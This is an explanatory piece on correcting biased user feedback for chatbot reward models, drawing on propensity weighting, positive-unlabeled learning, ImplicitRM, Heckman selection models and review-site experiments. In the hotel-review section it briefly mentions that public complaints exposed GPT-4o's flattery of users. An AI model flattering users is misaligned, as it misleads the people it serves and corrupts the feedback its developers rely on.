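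Schnabel and colleagues first tested the method on a set of film ratings whose gaps they had filled in artificially, so they knew every rating. They compared two sets of predictions whose true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173 when measured only on the ratings that simulated users chose to give, so the worse predictions looked much better. Weighting those ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly.

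With real people, someone has to estimate the propensities. For the Yahoo! listeners, the researchers used Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid \text{score } r) = \frac{P(\text{score } r \mid \text{rated})\; P(\text{rated})}{P(\text{score } r)}$$

The numerator can be computed from the logs. The denominator is the share of all songs that would get score r, which the researchers estimated from 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, about 2,700 ratings. Training with the resulting weights cut the mean squared error on the remaining random-song ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

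A small random sample would do the same for thumbs. Suppose that, in the earlier case of a million conversations with 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down, a few hundred randomly chosen users are all asked whether they were satisfied, all of them answer, and 80% say yes. Then 8,000 of about 800,000 satisfied users pressed a thumb, which is 1%, and 6,000 of about 200,000 dissatisfied users did, which is 3%. A few hundred answers are far too few to train a reward model, but they are enough to estimate these two rates, which can then be used to correct all 14,000 thumbs. This assumes that the two rates are the same for every kind of conversation, and the farewell example shows how badly that assumption can fail.

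In a second test, the researchers estimated the weights without a random sample. They asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. They estimated the propensities from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age group and whether the store had promoted the coat. The error on random coats fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in many ways, but one would expect a smaller gain here because the coat weights could reflect only what the researchers had recorded, while the Yahoo! weights depended on the score itself.

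Weighting also can't represent anyone whose chance of rating is zero, such as the ChatGPT users who didn't know the buttons existed. And it makes estimates less stable. Suppose 990 raters each count as ten users and another ten raters each count as 1,000. Those ten people then carry about half the total weight, and the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 39 people's ratings. Schnabel and colleagues note that overstating very small propensities can help, because it limits the largest weights, though it adds some bias. Sterner finds similar trade-offs in the design of review sites, where reducing one type of error often increases another.

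### Adding a prediction for every response

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a second model, which predicts satisfaction for every response, including the silent ones. Write mᵢ for the prediction and Oᵢ for whether the response got a rating (1 if so, 0 if not):

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ m_i + \frac{O_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - m_i) \right]$$

Suppose users were satisfied in 700 of 1,000 conversations, but the developer's model predicts a 75% chance of satisfaction in each, or 750 in total. Each user has a 10% chance of rating, and 70 of the 100 who rate are satisfied. The model predicted 75 satisfied raters, five too many. Dividing five by the 10% chance of rating gives an estimated excess of 50 among all users. Subtracting 50 from 750 gives 700, which is correct even though the predictions were wrong.

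If the predictions had been right, the actual ratings would not have fallen short of them, and the correction would have been zero even if the developer had the wrong propensity. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

The predictions and propensities can easily be wrong for the same reason. A developer would normally learn the predictions from the conversations that people rated. If dissatisfied users rate more often for reasons that the logs don't show, the predictions will be too low, and propensities estimated from the same logs will miss the difference too. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a small random sample of ratings to correct both. An inner stage trains the recommender on the plentiful biased ratings. An outer stage adjusts the propensities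 and predictions until the trained recommender also does well on the few unbiased ratings. Unbiased ratings are expensive, according to the paper, and the method relies heavily on a small number of them.

### Learning from likes alone

Ratings of coats and songs include low scores, but users who heart or copy a response give only positive feedback. The developer therefore has some responses that people liked and many more that might be good or bad. Computer scientists call learning from such data positive-unlabeled learning. The same problem arises in medicine, where a doctor's records identify some people who have a disease but don't establish that everyone else is healthy.

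The simplest assumption is that every good response has the same chance, c, of getting a like. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states this as e(x) = c, where e(x) is the chance that a good response with features x gets a label. The like rate is then c times the true satisfaction rate, so ranking responses by either rate gives the same order. Farewells and factual answers break this assumption, because a good farewell has a 4% chance of getting a like and a good factual answer has a 1% chance.

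A weaker assumption lets the chance of a like vary with anything the developer has recorded. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of search advertisements, which people click more often when they are near the top of the page. A developer who understands this effect can correct the data to remove the bias. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) estimates the propensities from the same data as the satisfaction rates, and this method beat the simpler approach in its tests. But if the chance of a like also depends on things the developer hasn't recorded, such as whether the user was in a hurry, the 2024 paper concludes that modelling becomes impossible.

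ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for clicks and copies, applies this thinking to reward models. It divides responses into four hidden groups, according to whether the user was satisfied and whether the user was disposed to act. One network estimates ŷ, the chance that the response satisfied the user, and another estimates t̂, the chance that the user was disposed to act.

| Hidden group | Chance before seeing the outcome | What the developer sees |
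|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, would act | ŷt̂ | Like |
| Satisfied, would not act | ŷ(1 − t̂) | Silence |
| Dissatisfied, would act | (1 − ŷ)t̂ | Silence |
| Dissatisfied, would not act | (1 − ŷ)(1 − t̂) | Silence |

Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the arithmetic stable, the chance that a silent user was satisfied is

$$w = \frac{\hat{y}\,(1-\hat{t})}{1 - \hat{y}\,\hat{t}}$$

For a liked response, w is 1. The loss for the reward model is ordinary cross-entropy with w in place of the missing label:

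$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, w_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i) \,\big]$$

A similar loss trains the network for t̂. Training alternates between computing the weights from the current estimates and updating both networks with those weights fixed. If ŷ is 0.8 and t̂ is 0.01, a silent response counts as about 80% satisfied. If t̂ is 0.9 instead, it counts as only 29% satisfied, because a satisfied user would probably have pressed like.

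Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every response already had a score. They converted each score to a label of good or bad, hid most of the labels during training to simulate silent users, and checked how well each method recovered them. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's scores explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
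|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (silence counts as bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| nnPU, a positive-unlabeled method | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, plain weighting explained less than half as much variance as no correction. Schnabel and colleagues had found that weighting never did worse than ignoring the bias in their simulations, even with poor propensities, but they had real low ratings. Here the weighting and doubly robust methods still counted every silence as a bad response, and changing the weight of a wrong label doesn't correct it. The ranking also depends on the measure. By average absolute error on HelpSteer, weighting was slightly better than no correction (0.379 against 0.391), and nnPU (0.269) beat ImplicitRM (0.292).

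The simulated silence was much simpler than that of real users. The researchers set the chance of acting at 100% after a good response and 50% after a bad one, then masked responses at random until a chosen share of the good ones showed a like. Bad responses never get likes in this setting, so the 50% figure doesn't affect the data. Every good response had the same chance of a like, whatever its subject, so the test left out the problem that motivated the method, which is that people copy facts but rarely copy conversation.

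This also makes one supporting result hard to interpret. When the team stopped ImplicitRM from updating its propensities, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219, and they take this as a sign that propensities differ between responses. But propensities don't differ among good responses in this data, so the drop more likely occurred because the frozen network was stuck at the wrong overall level. That kind of error lowers R² sharply, even though a reward model whose scores are all too low by the same factor would still rank responses correctly.

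The simulated users also gave feedback far more often than real ones. At the lowest setting, 10% of good responses got a like. If 80% of messages from Meta's chatbot are satisfactory, its rate of heart reactions implies that a satisfactory message has about a 0.125% chance of getting a heart, which is 80 times lower. However, ImplicitRM's advantage over no correction grew as likes became scarcer. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.10 when 90% of good responses got a like and 0.65 when 10% did.

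In a final experiment, the researchers used the reward models to train two small language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, one of the language models gave safe answers 92.6% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM and 83.8% when trained with the uncorrected reward model. But user satisfaction in that dataset was based on annotators' labels of how harmful a response was. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware would be more likely to copy the harmful answer than the refusal.

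### One number, two unknowns

ImplicitRM also has a problem that better simulations wouldn't fix. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct. But those chances depend on ŷ and t̂, and likes alone can't determine them.

The chance of a like is ŷ × t̂. In the running example, farewells satisfied 60% of users, and 4% of those users pressed like, so 2.4% of farewells got a like. If 4% of users had been satisfied and 60% of those had pressed like, the like rate would also have been 2.4%. The logs would be identical in both cases, so even ten times as much data would not distinguish them.

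ImplicitRM's training would stop at either answer. Suppose it starts with ŷ = 0.6 and t̂ = 0.04. The liked farewells, 2.4% of the total, count as fully satisfied, and each silent one counts as 59% satisfied. The average is 0.024 + 0.576 = 0.6, so the update doesn't change ŷ. If training starts with ŷ = 0.04 and t̂ = 0.6 instead, each silent farewell counts as 1.6% satisfied, and the average is 0.024 + 0.016 = 0.04. Training would also stop at any other pair of values whose product is 0.024.

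In practice the networks share what they learn across thousands of kinds of response, and this can favour some pairs over others. If the developer knew, for example, that the time of day affects whether people press buttons but not how good the answers are, variation over the day would carry information about t̂ alone. Without such knowledge, the result depends on where training starts and on the networks' architecture. The likes don't even show which of the two networks has learned satisfaction, because swapping their outputs would fit the data equally well.

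A developer can't choose between corrections by checking which one predicts likes most accurately, because even the best-fitting model doesn't show what silent users would have said. The developer needs information from outside the logs, or has to change how the product collects feedback.

### Requests sent at random

One such change is to ask for feedback after a random selection of responses. Because the selection is random, users who are asked and users who aren't are equally satisfied on average, so any difference in their ratings comes from who chooses to rate. This holds as long as the request affects only whether people rate, not the ratings they give.

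When only likes are recorded, asking users for ratings raises the lower limit on how many were satisfied. If a prominent request raised the farewells' like rate from 2.4% to 12%, at least 12% of users must have been satisfied, which would rule out the explanation in which only 4% were. The closer the like rate gets to the true satisfaction rate, the less propensity can vary.

The extra ratings can be much more informative when users can give either a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Suppose that in another million conversations like the earlier ones, a request for ratings raises everyone's chance of pressing a thumb by two percentage points, from 1% to 3% for satisfied users and from 3% to 5% for dissatisfied users.

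| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 8,000 | 6,000 | 57% |
| Request | 24,000 | 10,000 | 71% |
| Extra thumbs | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

The positivity rate is wrong in both groups but right among the extra thumbs, because the request raised the response rate equally for satisfied and dissatisfied users. If it had raised the rate by two percentage points for satisfied users and four for dissatisfied ones, the extra thumbs would have been 67% positive. The method therefore replaces an assumption about who volunteers a rating with one about who responds to a request. The new assumption is easier to test, because the developer can send requests of different strengths and check whether the positivity rate among the extra thumbs stays the same.

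When it doesn't stay the same, the developer can try to extrapolate. James Heckman, an economist, published the standard method in 1979. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) describes it as building a theory of the missing answers and using the theory to fill them in. The theory has two parts. A person's score is y = xβ + ε, where x stands for recorded facts and ε for everything else that affects the score. The person rates if zγ + ν is above zero, where z includes the random request and ν is the person's unrecorded inclination to rate. If ε and ν follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of ε, the average score among people who rate is

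$$E[\,y \mid \text{rated}\,] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)}$$

Here Φ(zγ) is the chance of rating and φ is the height of the bell curve at the same point. The term λ is large when few people rate and falls to zero when everyone does. The analyst estimates each person's chance of rating, then estimates how scores change with λ, and then calculates the average score at λ = 0.

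Suppose users rate conversations out of 100. Without a request, 1% respond and their average is 60. With one, 5% respond and their average is 64. The users who rated only because of the request must have averaged 65, since they make up four-fifths of the second group and (4 × 65 + 60) / 5 = 64. This assumes only that the request changed nobody's score and put off nobody who would have rated anyway, so it doesn't need a bell curve. Heckman's method also estimates what the average would be if everyone responded. λ is about 2.67 without the request and 2.06 with it, so the average rises by 4 points as λ falls by 0.6. Continuing that trend to λ = 0, where everyone responds, gives an average of about 78.

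The last step extends a pattern seen between response rates of 1% and 5% to 100%, and the result depends on the assumed bell curve. If the average score instead rose steadily with the logarithm of the response rate, the same two data points would give an overall average of 71. A third group with a stronger request would be of limited help in choosing between the two curves. At a response rate of 20%, they predict averages of 68.4 and 67.4, so the developer would need a great many ratings to tell which was right.

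Academic surveys already use this design. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) randomly varied the incentives and reminders in its emails to researchers. The response rate was 1.9% for people who got neither and about 4.5% for those who got both incentives and two reminders. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), professors at American universities got no incentive, a lottery ticket for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both. The paper also compares the grants and publications of professors who answered with those of professors who didn't. A chatbot developer could similarly compare the topics and lengths of rated and unrated conversations.

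The size of the λ term gives a rough test for hidden selection. If scores don't change as incentives bring in more people, the volunteers may be typical of all users. But when more than 95% of people stay silent even under the strongest combination of incentives, stable scores among the few who respond are weak evidence about the rest.

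## Asking for ratings differently

A company can rely less on assumptions about users who don't leave ratings if it changes whom it asks, what it offers them and how it words the question. Review sites have tried several such changes on real customers.

### Asking one guest in four

Asking a random sample of customers for reviews is meant to reduce underreporting bias. Karaman studied such requests at a hotel group with more than 4,000 hotels. The group emailed guests a private satisfaction survey, usually two days after checkout. From 2014, it also asked a random quarter of the guests who completed the survey to post a public review. The rest could still post one unprompted on the hotel's website. From the survey, Karaman had a private score from 1 to 10 for all 389,789 guests, including those who never posted a review.

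The table shows the chance that a guest posted a review, calculated from Karaman's fitted model.

| Private score | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Among guests the hotel didn't ask, those who gave the lowest score were more than six times as likely to post as those who gave a 7, compared with only 1.6 times as likely among guests it did ask.

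The average didn't get more accurate, though. At a typical hotel, guests' private scores were equivalent to 4.41 stars, and Karaman's model predicts a public average of about 4.5 whether the hotel asks everyone or no one. Delighted guests are over-represented either way. Without requests, extra complaints offset part of the extra praise. Requests reduce both the extra complaints and the extra praise, so the average hardly changes.

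Only about 2% of guests answered the private survey. Roughly half of the respondents the hotel then asked for a review agreed, so even if it had asked every respondent, the reviews would have come from about 1% of the guests it emailed. Karaman suggests that so many agreed because people who have just granted a small favour tend to grant a larger one. Guests asked for a review without a survey first would probably agree much less often.

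The experiment also found that herding offset some of the distortion from self-selection. Guests who posted unprompted saw the hotel's average score while they wrote, and the further their private score was from it, the more they moved their public score towards it. Guests who came from the survey saw no average and mostly kept their private scores, probably in part because the hotel had filled these in for them. Karaman estimates that the variance of private scores was 0.69 among all guests and 0.90 among unprompted reviewers, whose public scores had a variance of 0.77. Herding therefore removed more than half of the excess variance that self-selection caused, so hiding the average from these reviewers would have made their scores less representative.

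Requests may also move complaints out of public view. The hotel group had first tried them for one week at randomly chosen hotels. Over 120 days, one-star reviews on TripAdvisor fell by 48% at these hotels relative to the others. This estimate is shaky because it is based on a fall from about 44 reviews to 27 across 151 hotels, and one week of requests seems too little to cause such a large drop. The possibility still matters for chatbots because public complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

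### Requests inside a chatbot

A chatbot company can ask for a rating after a random reply, or show two replies and ask which is better. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe something close to the second method in ChatGPT's May 2023 interface, which prompted users who regenerated an answer to rate the new one as better, worse or the same. But people mostly regenerate answers they dislike, so these comparisons provide little information about answers that were fine the first time. Comparisons shown at random would cover both kinds of answer.

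The company can also choose where to ask. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, point out that shops aim their requests at reviewers, although future buyers are the ones who benefit. A developer could ask more often where its reward model is least certain, then use inverse propensity weighting to calculate overall satisfaction. It knows the chances of asking exactly because it sets them, but it still doesn't know who will ignore the request.

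Requests for ratings interrupt people, and some will press anything to dismiss them. Suppose two short replies satisfy 90% and 70% of users, and one user in five presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down at random. The replies then get 82% and 66% thumbs-up, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. The order can change if some replies get more careless ratings than others. If half of the users didn't read a long reply and pressed thumbs-up to dismiss the request, a reply that satisfies only 60% of its readers would get 80% thumbs-up, more than the 66% for the short reply that satisfies 70%.

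Careless clicks bias comparisons between two replies less than ratings of a single reply, because the developer can randomly choose which reply goes on the left. The careless clicks then split evenly between the two replies and pull the result towards 50%. A visible "skip" button should reduce the number of careless clicks. The developer can also test whether the requests drive people away by comparing how often users return when they are asked and when they are not.

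### Paying for ratings

Offering payment is a stronger way to ask people who have already ignored an ordinary request. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings with no reviews. When a guest hadn't written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review.

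| | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who reviewed | 24.2% | 37.1% |
| Average score | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| Share of reviews with five stars | 63% | 58% |

If the coupon didn't change the scores of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, and just under half were five-star. The reviews Airbnb had been missing were therefore less enthusiastic than the ones it already had. Harsher judges don't seem to be the reason, because among reviewers with a history on the site, those in the two groups had given five stars about equally often on earlier trips.

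The coupon disproportionately drew reviews from guests on cheaper trips, presumably because $25 means more to people on a budget. Reviewed trips cost an average of $606 in the coupon group and $639 in the other. Many of the worst stays also went unreviewed. In the coupon group, guests who didn't write a review were more likely to have complained to Airbnb than guests who did.

Payment may also have made people rate more generously. Among listings whose first review gave five stars, those in the coupon group had later scores about 0.02 stars lower, so a five-star review there seems to have been a slightly weaker sign of quality. The difference is tiny, and Fradkin and Holtz urge caution because they had to sort listings by a score that the coupon itself could affect.

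The extra reviews didn't raise the number of nights booked or hosts' revenue. Later guests at the coupon listings spent about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, perhaps because they were less happy with their stay. Fradkin and Holtz partly blame Airbnb's score display, which rounded averages to the nearest half star and hid them until a listing had three ratings. A reward model can learn from every rating without rounding, so extra ratings may be worth more to a chatbot developer than they were to Airbnb.

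On Amazon, by contrast, payment raised scores. Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, collected about 654,000 reviews from 2016, when sellers could still give reviewers free or discounted products if the reviewers disclosed it. Reviews with a disclosure averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 4.08 for verified buyers. The gap was 0.48 stars for the same product after adjusting for timing and the reviewer's record.

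Some of that gap arises because sellers pick generous reviewers. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues studied 620 of Amazon's top-ranked reviewers who had written both kinds of review. The same person gave 0.17 stars more when a seller had supplied the product. These prolific reviewers may not be typical, but the incentive seems to have raised the ratings they gave. In a separate sample of appliances and electronics, ratings were inflated most for the worst products.

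Amazon's Vine programme also hands out free products, but Amazon invites the reviewers, and sellers don't know who those reviewers are. Park and colleagues found no detectable inflation in Vine reviews of 432 products. They argue that a reviewer who depends on a seller for the next free product has a reason to please that seller, while Amazon gains little from inflated praise for any one product. This would also explain why Airbnb's coupon, which guests got regardless of what they wrote, didn't raise the average rating.

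A chatbot company makes the product being rated, like a seller, but needs honest ratings to improve it. It can at least pay the same for a thumbs-down as for a thumbs-up and choose whom to pay next at random. Paying a random half of the people it asks would show whether payment changes the scores, but the company couldn't correct the paid scores just by subtracting the average difference. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and payment adds half a star to bad answers and nothing to good ones. Subtracting the average, a quarter of a star, from every paid rating would leave the bad answers rated too high and the good ones too low.

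A company can also pay for criticism. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a contest for reports of possible risks and harms, and Cooper and Zafiroglu note that winners got $500 in API credits. The entries couldn't show how often ChatGPT went wrong, but people who are unusually good at finding rare faults are more useful for that task than a representative sample.

### Hiding each review until both are in

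On Airbnb, guests and hosts review each other. Until 2014, each could read the other's review before writing their own, so a guest might praise a disappointing host for fear of a bad review in return. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a test of a remedy in May and June 2014. For a randomly chosen group of listings, Airbnb hid each review until both sides had written one or the time limit had passed.

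People became a little more critical. The share of guests giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that negative remarks became 12% more common in guests' reviews and 17% more common in hosts'. One-star ratings by guests fell by 31%, because guests could no longer take revenge for a bad review. The average score fell by only 0.25%. Fear had been raising some scores while revenge lowered others, so most of the change didn't show in the average.

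Hosts also wrote about 10% more reviews and guests about 2% more. When one side had written first, the other was much more likely to respond within a day. Fradkin and colleagues attribute this partly to curiosity, because people had to write a review to see the one about them. However, the more honest reviews didn't measurably help guests and hosts avoid bad matches.

A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so most button feedback needs no such protection. It would if the chatbot visibly reacted to a thumbs-down, for example by apologising at length or replying curtly, because users might then press thumbs-up to avoid that reaction. Annotators are under more pressure when a supervisor checks their work. If each has to record a judgment before seeing the other's, neither can simply go along with the other.

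The use of curiosity carries over more directly. On Arena, wanting to see the hidden model names gives visitors a reason to vote whichever answer they prefer, and it costs the site nothing. But visitors who only want to see the names can vote without reading the answers, so curiosity can also produce careless votes.

### Labels that refer to past experience

Rating inflation and ceilings call for changing the question itself. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested this on an online labour market in a study published in 2021. They added a question about the freelancer to the employers' feedback form and randomly varied its wording and answer options. Some versions replaced stars with specific, mostly positive descriptions, such as that the freelancer was better than others the employer had hired. These versions produced much less inflated scores than the numerical scale. An employer who feels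 mean giving four stars may be comfortable saying that a freelancer was good but not the best.

Rewording the question can help with thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, as the earlier example of four equally spaced answers shows. Suppose a developer replaces "Was this a good answer?" with "Was this one of the best answers you've had?", and this raises each user's bar for a thumbs-up by four points.

| Answer | "Good answer": yes | "One of the best": yes |
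|---|---|---|
| Poor | 27% | 1% |
| Passable | 73% | 5% |
| Good | 95% | 27% |
| Excellent | 99% | 73% |

The new question separates good answers from excellent ones by 46 percentage points instead of four, but it barely separates poor answers from passable ones. Switching to it would help a developer whose model rarely fails. A developer who still needs to find failures should offer several labels, with more of them in the part of the range where most answers fall.

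When a product keeps improving, labels of this kind measure recent change more than quality. If a model gets better by the same amount every month and users compare each answer with last month's, the share who say "better than usual" could stay the same for years. If progress then stopped, the share would fall, even though the model would be better than ever. New users also have little to compare with, and people who use a stronger chatbot as well will judge the same answer more harshly.

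Holtz and Fradkin suggest that sites could also leave the scores unchanged and display each one relative to everyone else's. A shopper could then see that 4.7 stars is below average, but this can't separate scores that are all at the maximum.

### Strict and lenient raters

Developers can adjust for leniency after collecting scores if different people have rated some of the same responses. For example, Ana and Ben might both rate responses A and B, while only Ana rates C and only Ben rates D.

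| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | – | 5 |

D's raw score is one point higher than C's, but Ben gave A and B two points more than Ana did. If he is that much more lenient in general, Ana would have given D a 3, and C is the better response.

Without A and B, nobody could tell whether Ben is a generous rater or just saw better responses. PRISM's normalised scores have the same weakness. A developer who uses annotators can avoid the problem by assigning responses at random or by giving every annotator a few of the same responses.

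Two shared responses are weak evidence, because Ben may have liked those two for some other reason. A common remedy is to make only part of the adjustment. If d is the average gap on n shared responses, σ² the variance of the random error in one gap and τ² the variance of the true differences in leniency between raters, the best estimate of the difference in leniency is

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\; d$$

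If σ² is twice τ², a two-point gap on two shared responses justifies an adjustment of one point, which would leave C and D tied at 4. The same gap on 20 shared responses would justify an adjustment of 1.8 points, which would put C ahead of D.

Pairwise comparisons don't need adjusting for a rater's strictness when one person sees both responses. Button feedback needs this adjustment most, but it is also the hardest to adjust because each user rates answers to their own questions. A developer could compare a user's thumbs with the thumbs that similar answers usually get, but someone who asks unusually hard questions would then look strict, and most people leave too few thumbs to judge. It is easier to limit each user's total weight, for example by giving someone with 200 thumbs no more than someone with ten. This stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the data, although the people who leave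 ratings may still not be typical users.

### Whose opinion should count

Before correcting for unrepresentative raters, a developer has to decide whom the ratings should represent. If the answer is "our users", the developer still has to choose whether to count each person equally or each conversation equally. Suppose a chatbot has 100 heavy users who each have 300 conversations a month, and 900 occasional users who each have ten. Of the heavy users, 80% prefer terse answers, compared with 40% of the occasional users. Counting each person equally, 44% prefer terse answers. Counting each conversation equally, the figure is 71%. Either method is reasonable, but a developer training one style to suit the majority would choose terse answers only if it counted conversations.

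A chatbot's answers can affect people who never use it. When a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, only the landlord rates the answer, even though the letter affects the tenant. A lawyer could say whether the letter is legal, which the landlord may not know. Asking a more representative sample of landlords wouldn't add the tenant's view or the lawyer's.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that feedback buttons only let people judge single answers, and only on their own. Users can't discuss what they want with each other, and the public has no way to say which uses of chatbots it objects to. People with poor internet access or little confidence with computers are likely to be missing from the feedback altogether. Cooper and Zafiroglu call for ongoing discussions between AI companies and the groups their products affect, but concede that letting people debate rules for a model's answers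 wouldn't by itself change who holds the power.

Discussions could shape the guidelines that annotators follow, and so affect every label, even though they don't produce millions of training labels themselves. Different questions also call for different judges. Users know best whether an answer was useful or irritating in tone. Experts should judge whether medical or legal advice is correct, since ordinary raters often can't tell. When an answer could harm someone other than the user, neither group's approval is enough, and the developer needs a rule or someone to speak for the person affected.

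### Weighting raters to match a population

Once a developer has chosen a target population, it can recruit people to match it. Kirk and colleagues did this for part of PRISM, with British and American samples that matched each country's census. A developer who already has the ratings can weight them instead. Survey researchers give each person in a group the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the raters}}$$

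Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, but 800 of its 1,000 raters are. A chatty reply pleases 80% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones, so the raw approval rate is 72%. Weighting the raters to match the users counts each younger rater as 0.625 of a person and each older one as 2.5, which lowers the approval rate to 60%. The weighted figure is less precise, with about the same margin of error as an unweighted sample of 640 raters.

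Survey methodologists have begun to apply this to training data. In 2025, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues proposed copying the labels of under-represented annotators until each group has its share. In simulations on offensive language, an unbalanced group of annotators barely affected how often a model picked the right label, but it made the model's probabilities less accurate. For example, the chatty reply has majority approval at both 72% and 60%, so a test that checks only the majority view would show no difference, but the reply's score in log-odds falls from 0.94 to 0.41. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward model's score, so the error could matter more there than such a test would suggest.

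To weight ratings by group, developers need to know which group each rater belongs to. Annotators can fill in a form, but a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down hasn't given their age, and many users would object to a chatbot that asked or guessed. Developers can more easily weight by things they already record, such as country, topic and how often a person uses the product, though these may have little to do with taste.

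The method also assumes that raters resemble the people in their group who don't rate. Older users who press feedback buttons may be unusually keen on technology or unusually annoyed by it. If younger users as a whole approve of the chatty reply 80% of the time and older users 70%, the true approval rate is 75%. Weighting would have moved the estimate further from that rate, from 72% to 60%, because it gave more influence to the 200 least typical raters. The developer would not see this error in the weighted data. To find it, the developer would have to survey a random sample of older users who had never rated a reply, and persuade most of them to answer.

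## Reading satisfaction from what users write

People who leave a score often add a few words, and chatbot users write messages whether or not they rate the responses. A developer can use this text to check whether scores have drifted and to learn something about people who never rate anything.

### Wine ratings that rose while the reviews stayed the same

The average rating on Vivino, a site where people log and review wines, rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, tested whether drinkers had become more satisfied or just more generous with their ratings. They took about 5.4 million English reviews that had both a score and a comment, and turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its words and how they were combined. They then trained several models on 80% of the reviews to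 predict the stars from those numbers, and tested them on the rest.

The models' input did not include the date, so they would predict the same score for a comment whether someone wrote it in 2014 or 2020. The average predicted score hardly changed, going from 3.76 to 3.77. People were giving more stars to wines they described in much the same way. A separate measure of the wording's positivity also stayed flat.

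The labour-market study of rating inflation trained only on the earliest comments, but Janssen and Ribar trained on all years together. Their predictions therefore reflect an average standard across the years, so only the trend in the gap between predicted and actual scores is informative. The predicted scores were above the actual scores in 2014 and slightly below them by the end of 2020.

The method assumes that written reviews inflate less than star ratings. Janssen and Ribar argue that a drinker may feel less guilty writing that a wine lacks acid than giving it one star, may expect the text not to affect rankings, and can soften a criticism with a "but". If written praise had inflated too, the predicted scores would have risen, but they didn't.

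A more serious worry is that the comments might be too vague to show a real improvement. The predictions were typically off by about 0.6 stars, and a comment like "Great with slow cooked lamb shanks" gives a model little information about the wine's quality. If the comments captured only a third of the variation in quality, a true rise of 0.19 stars would appear as a predicted rise of about 0.06. That is still well above 0.01, so better wine probably explains little of the increase.

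Herding might explain some of the rise in scores. The researchers collected at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the early reviews in their data come disproportionately from wines that few people reviewed. They cite evidence that popular wines get higher scores on Vivino. If drinkers give popular wines extra stars because others like them, the shift towards popular wines in later reviews would raise the scores without changing the comments.

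Inflation also affected experienced users' scores. Scores from the users with the most followers rose about as much as everyone else's, although these users' comments predicted their scores more accurately.

Anthropic could run a similar test on the rise in Claude's positivity rate. It would train a model to predict thumbs from users' messages in late 2024, when about 73% of thumbs were positive, then apply it to rated conversations from late 2025, when about 84% were. If the model still predicted 73%, the rise would more likely be due to lower standards than to better answers.

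### Messages in place of thumbs

*Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant, and tested whether developers' own messages could make up for the missing ratings. The researchers randomly chose 372 regular users and collected nine weeks of their conversations from spring 2025, about 36,000 messages. A language model rated the tone of each message as a reaction to the answer before it. The model rated pasted error messages as angry, so a second step separated them from what the developer had written.

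The model could score 83% of the messages, all but the first in each conversation, which isn't a reaction to anything. About 7% of all messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The 8% scored as negative or positive outnumber the messages with thumbs ratings by more than 13 to 1.

Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases. The labelled tone also tended to agree with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a tone that wasn't neutral. Errors matter most among the messages labelled neutral because that group is so large. If a quarter of those messages actually expressed a judgment, the model would have missed judgments in 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as it flagged.

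In this study, complaints outnumbered praise by seven to one, whereas about 80% of the thumbs ratings on Claude were positive. The two products have different users, but the main reason is probably the purpose of the feedback. Developers whose code won't compile have to write back to get a fix, but they can leave without replying when it works.

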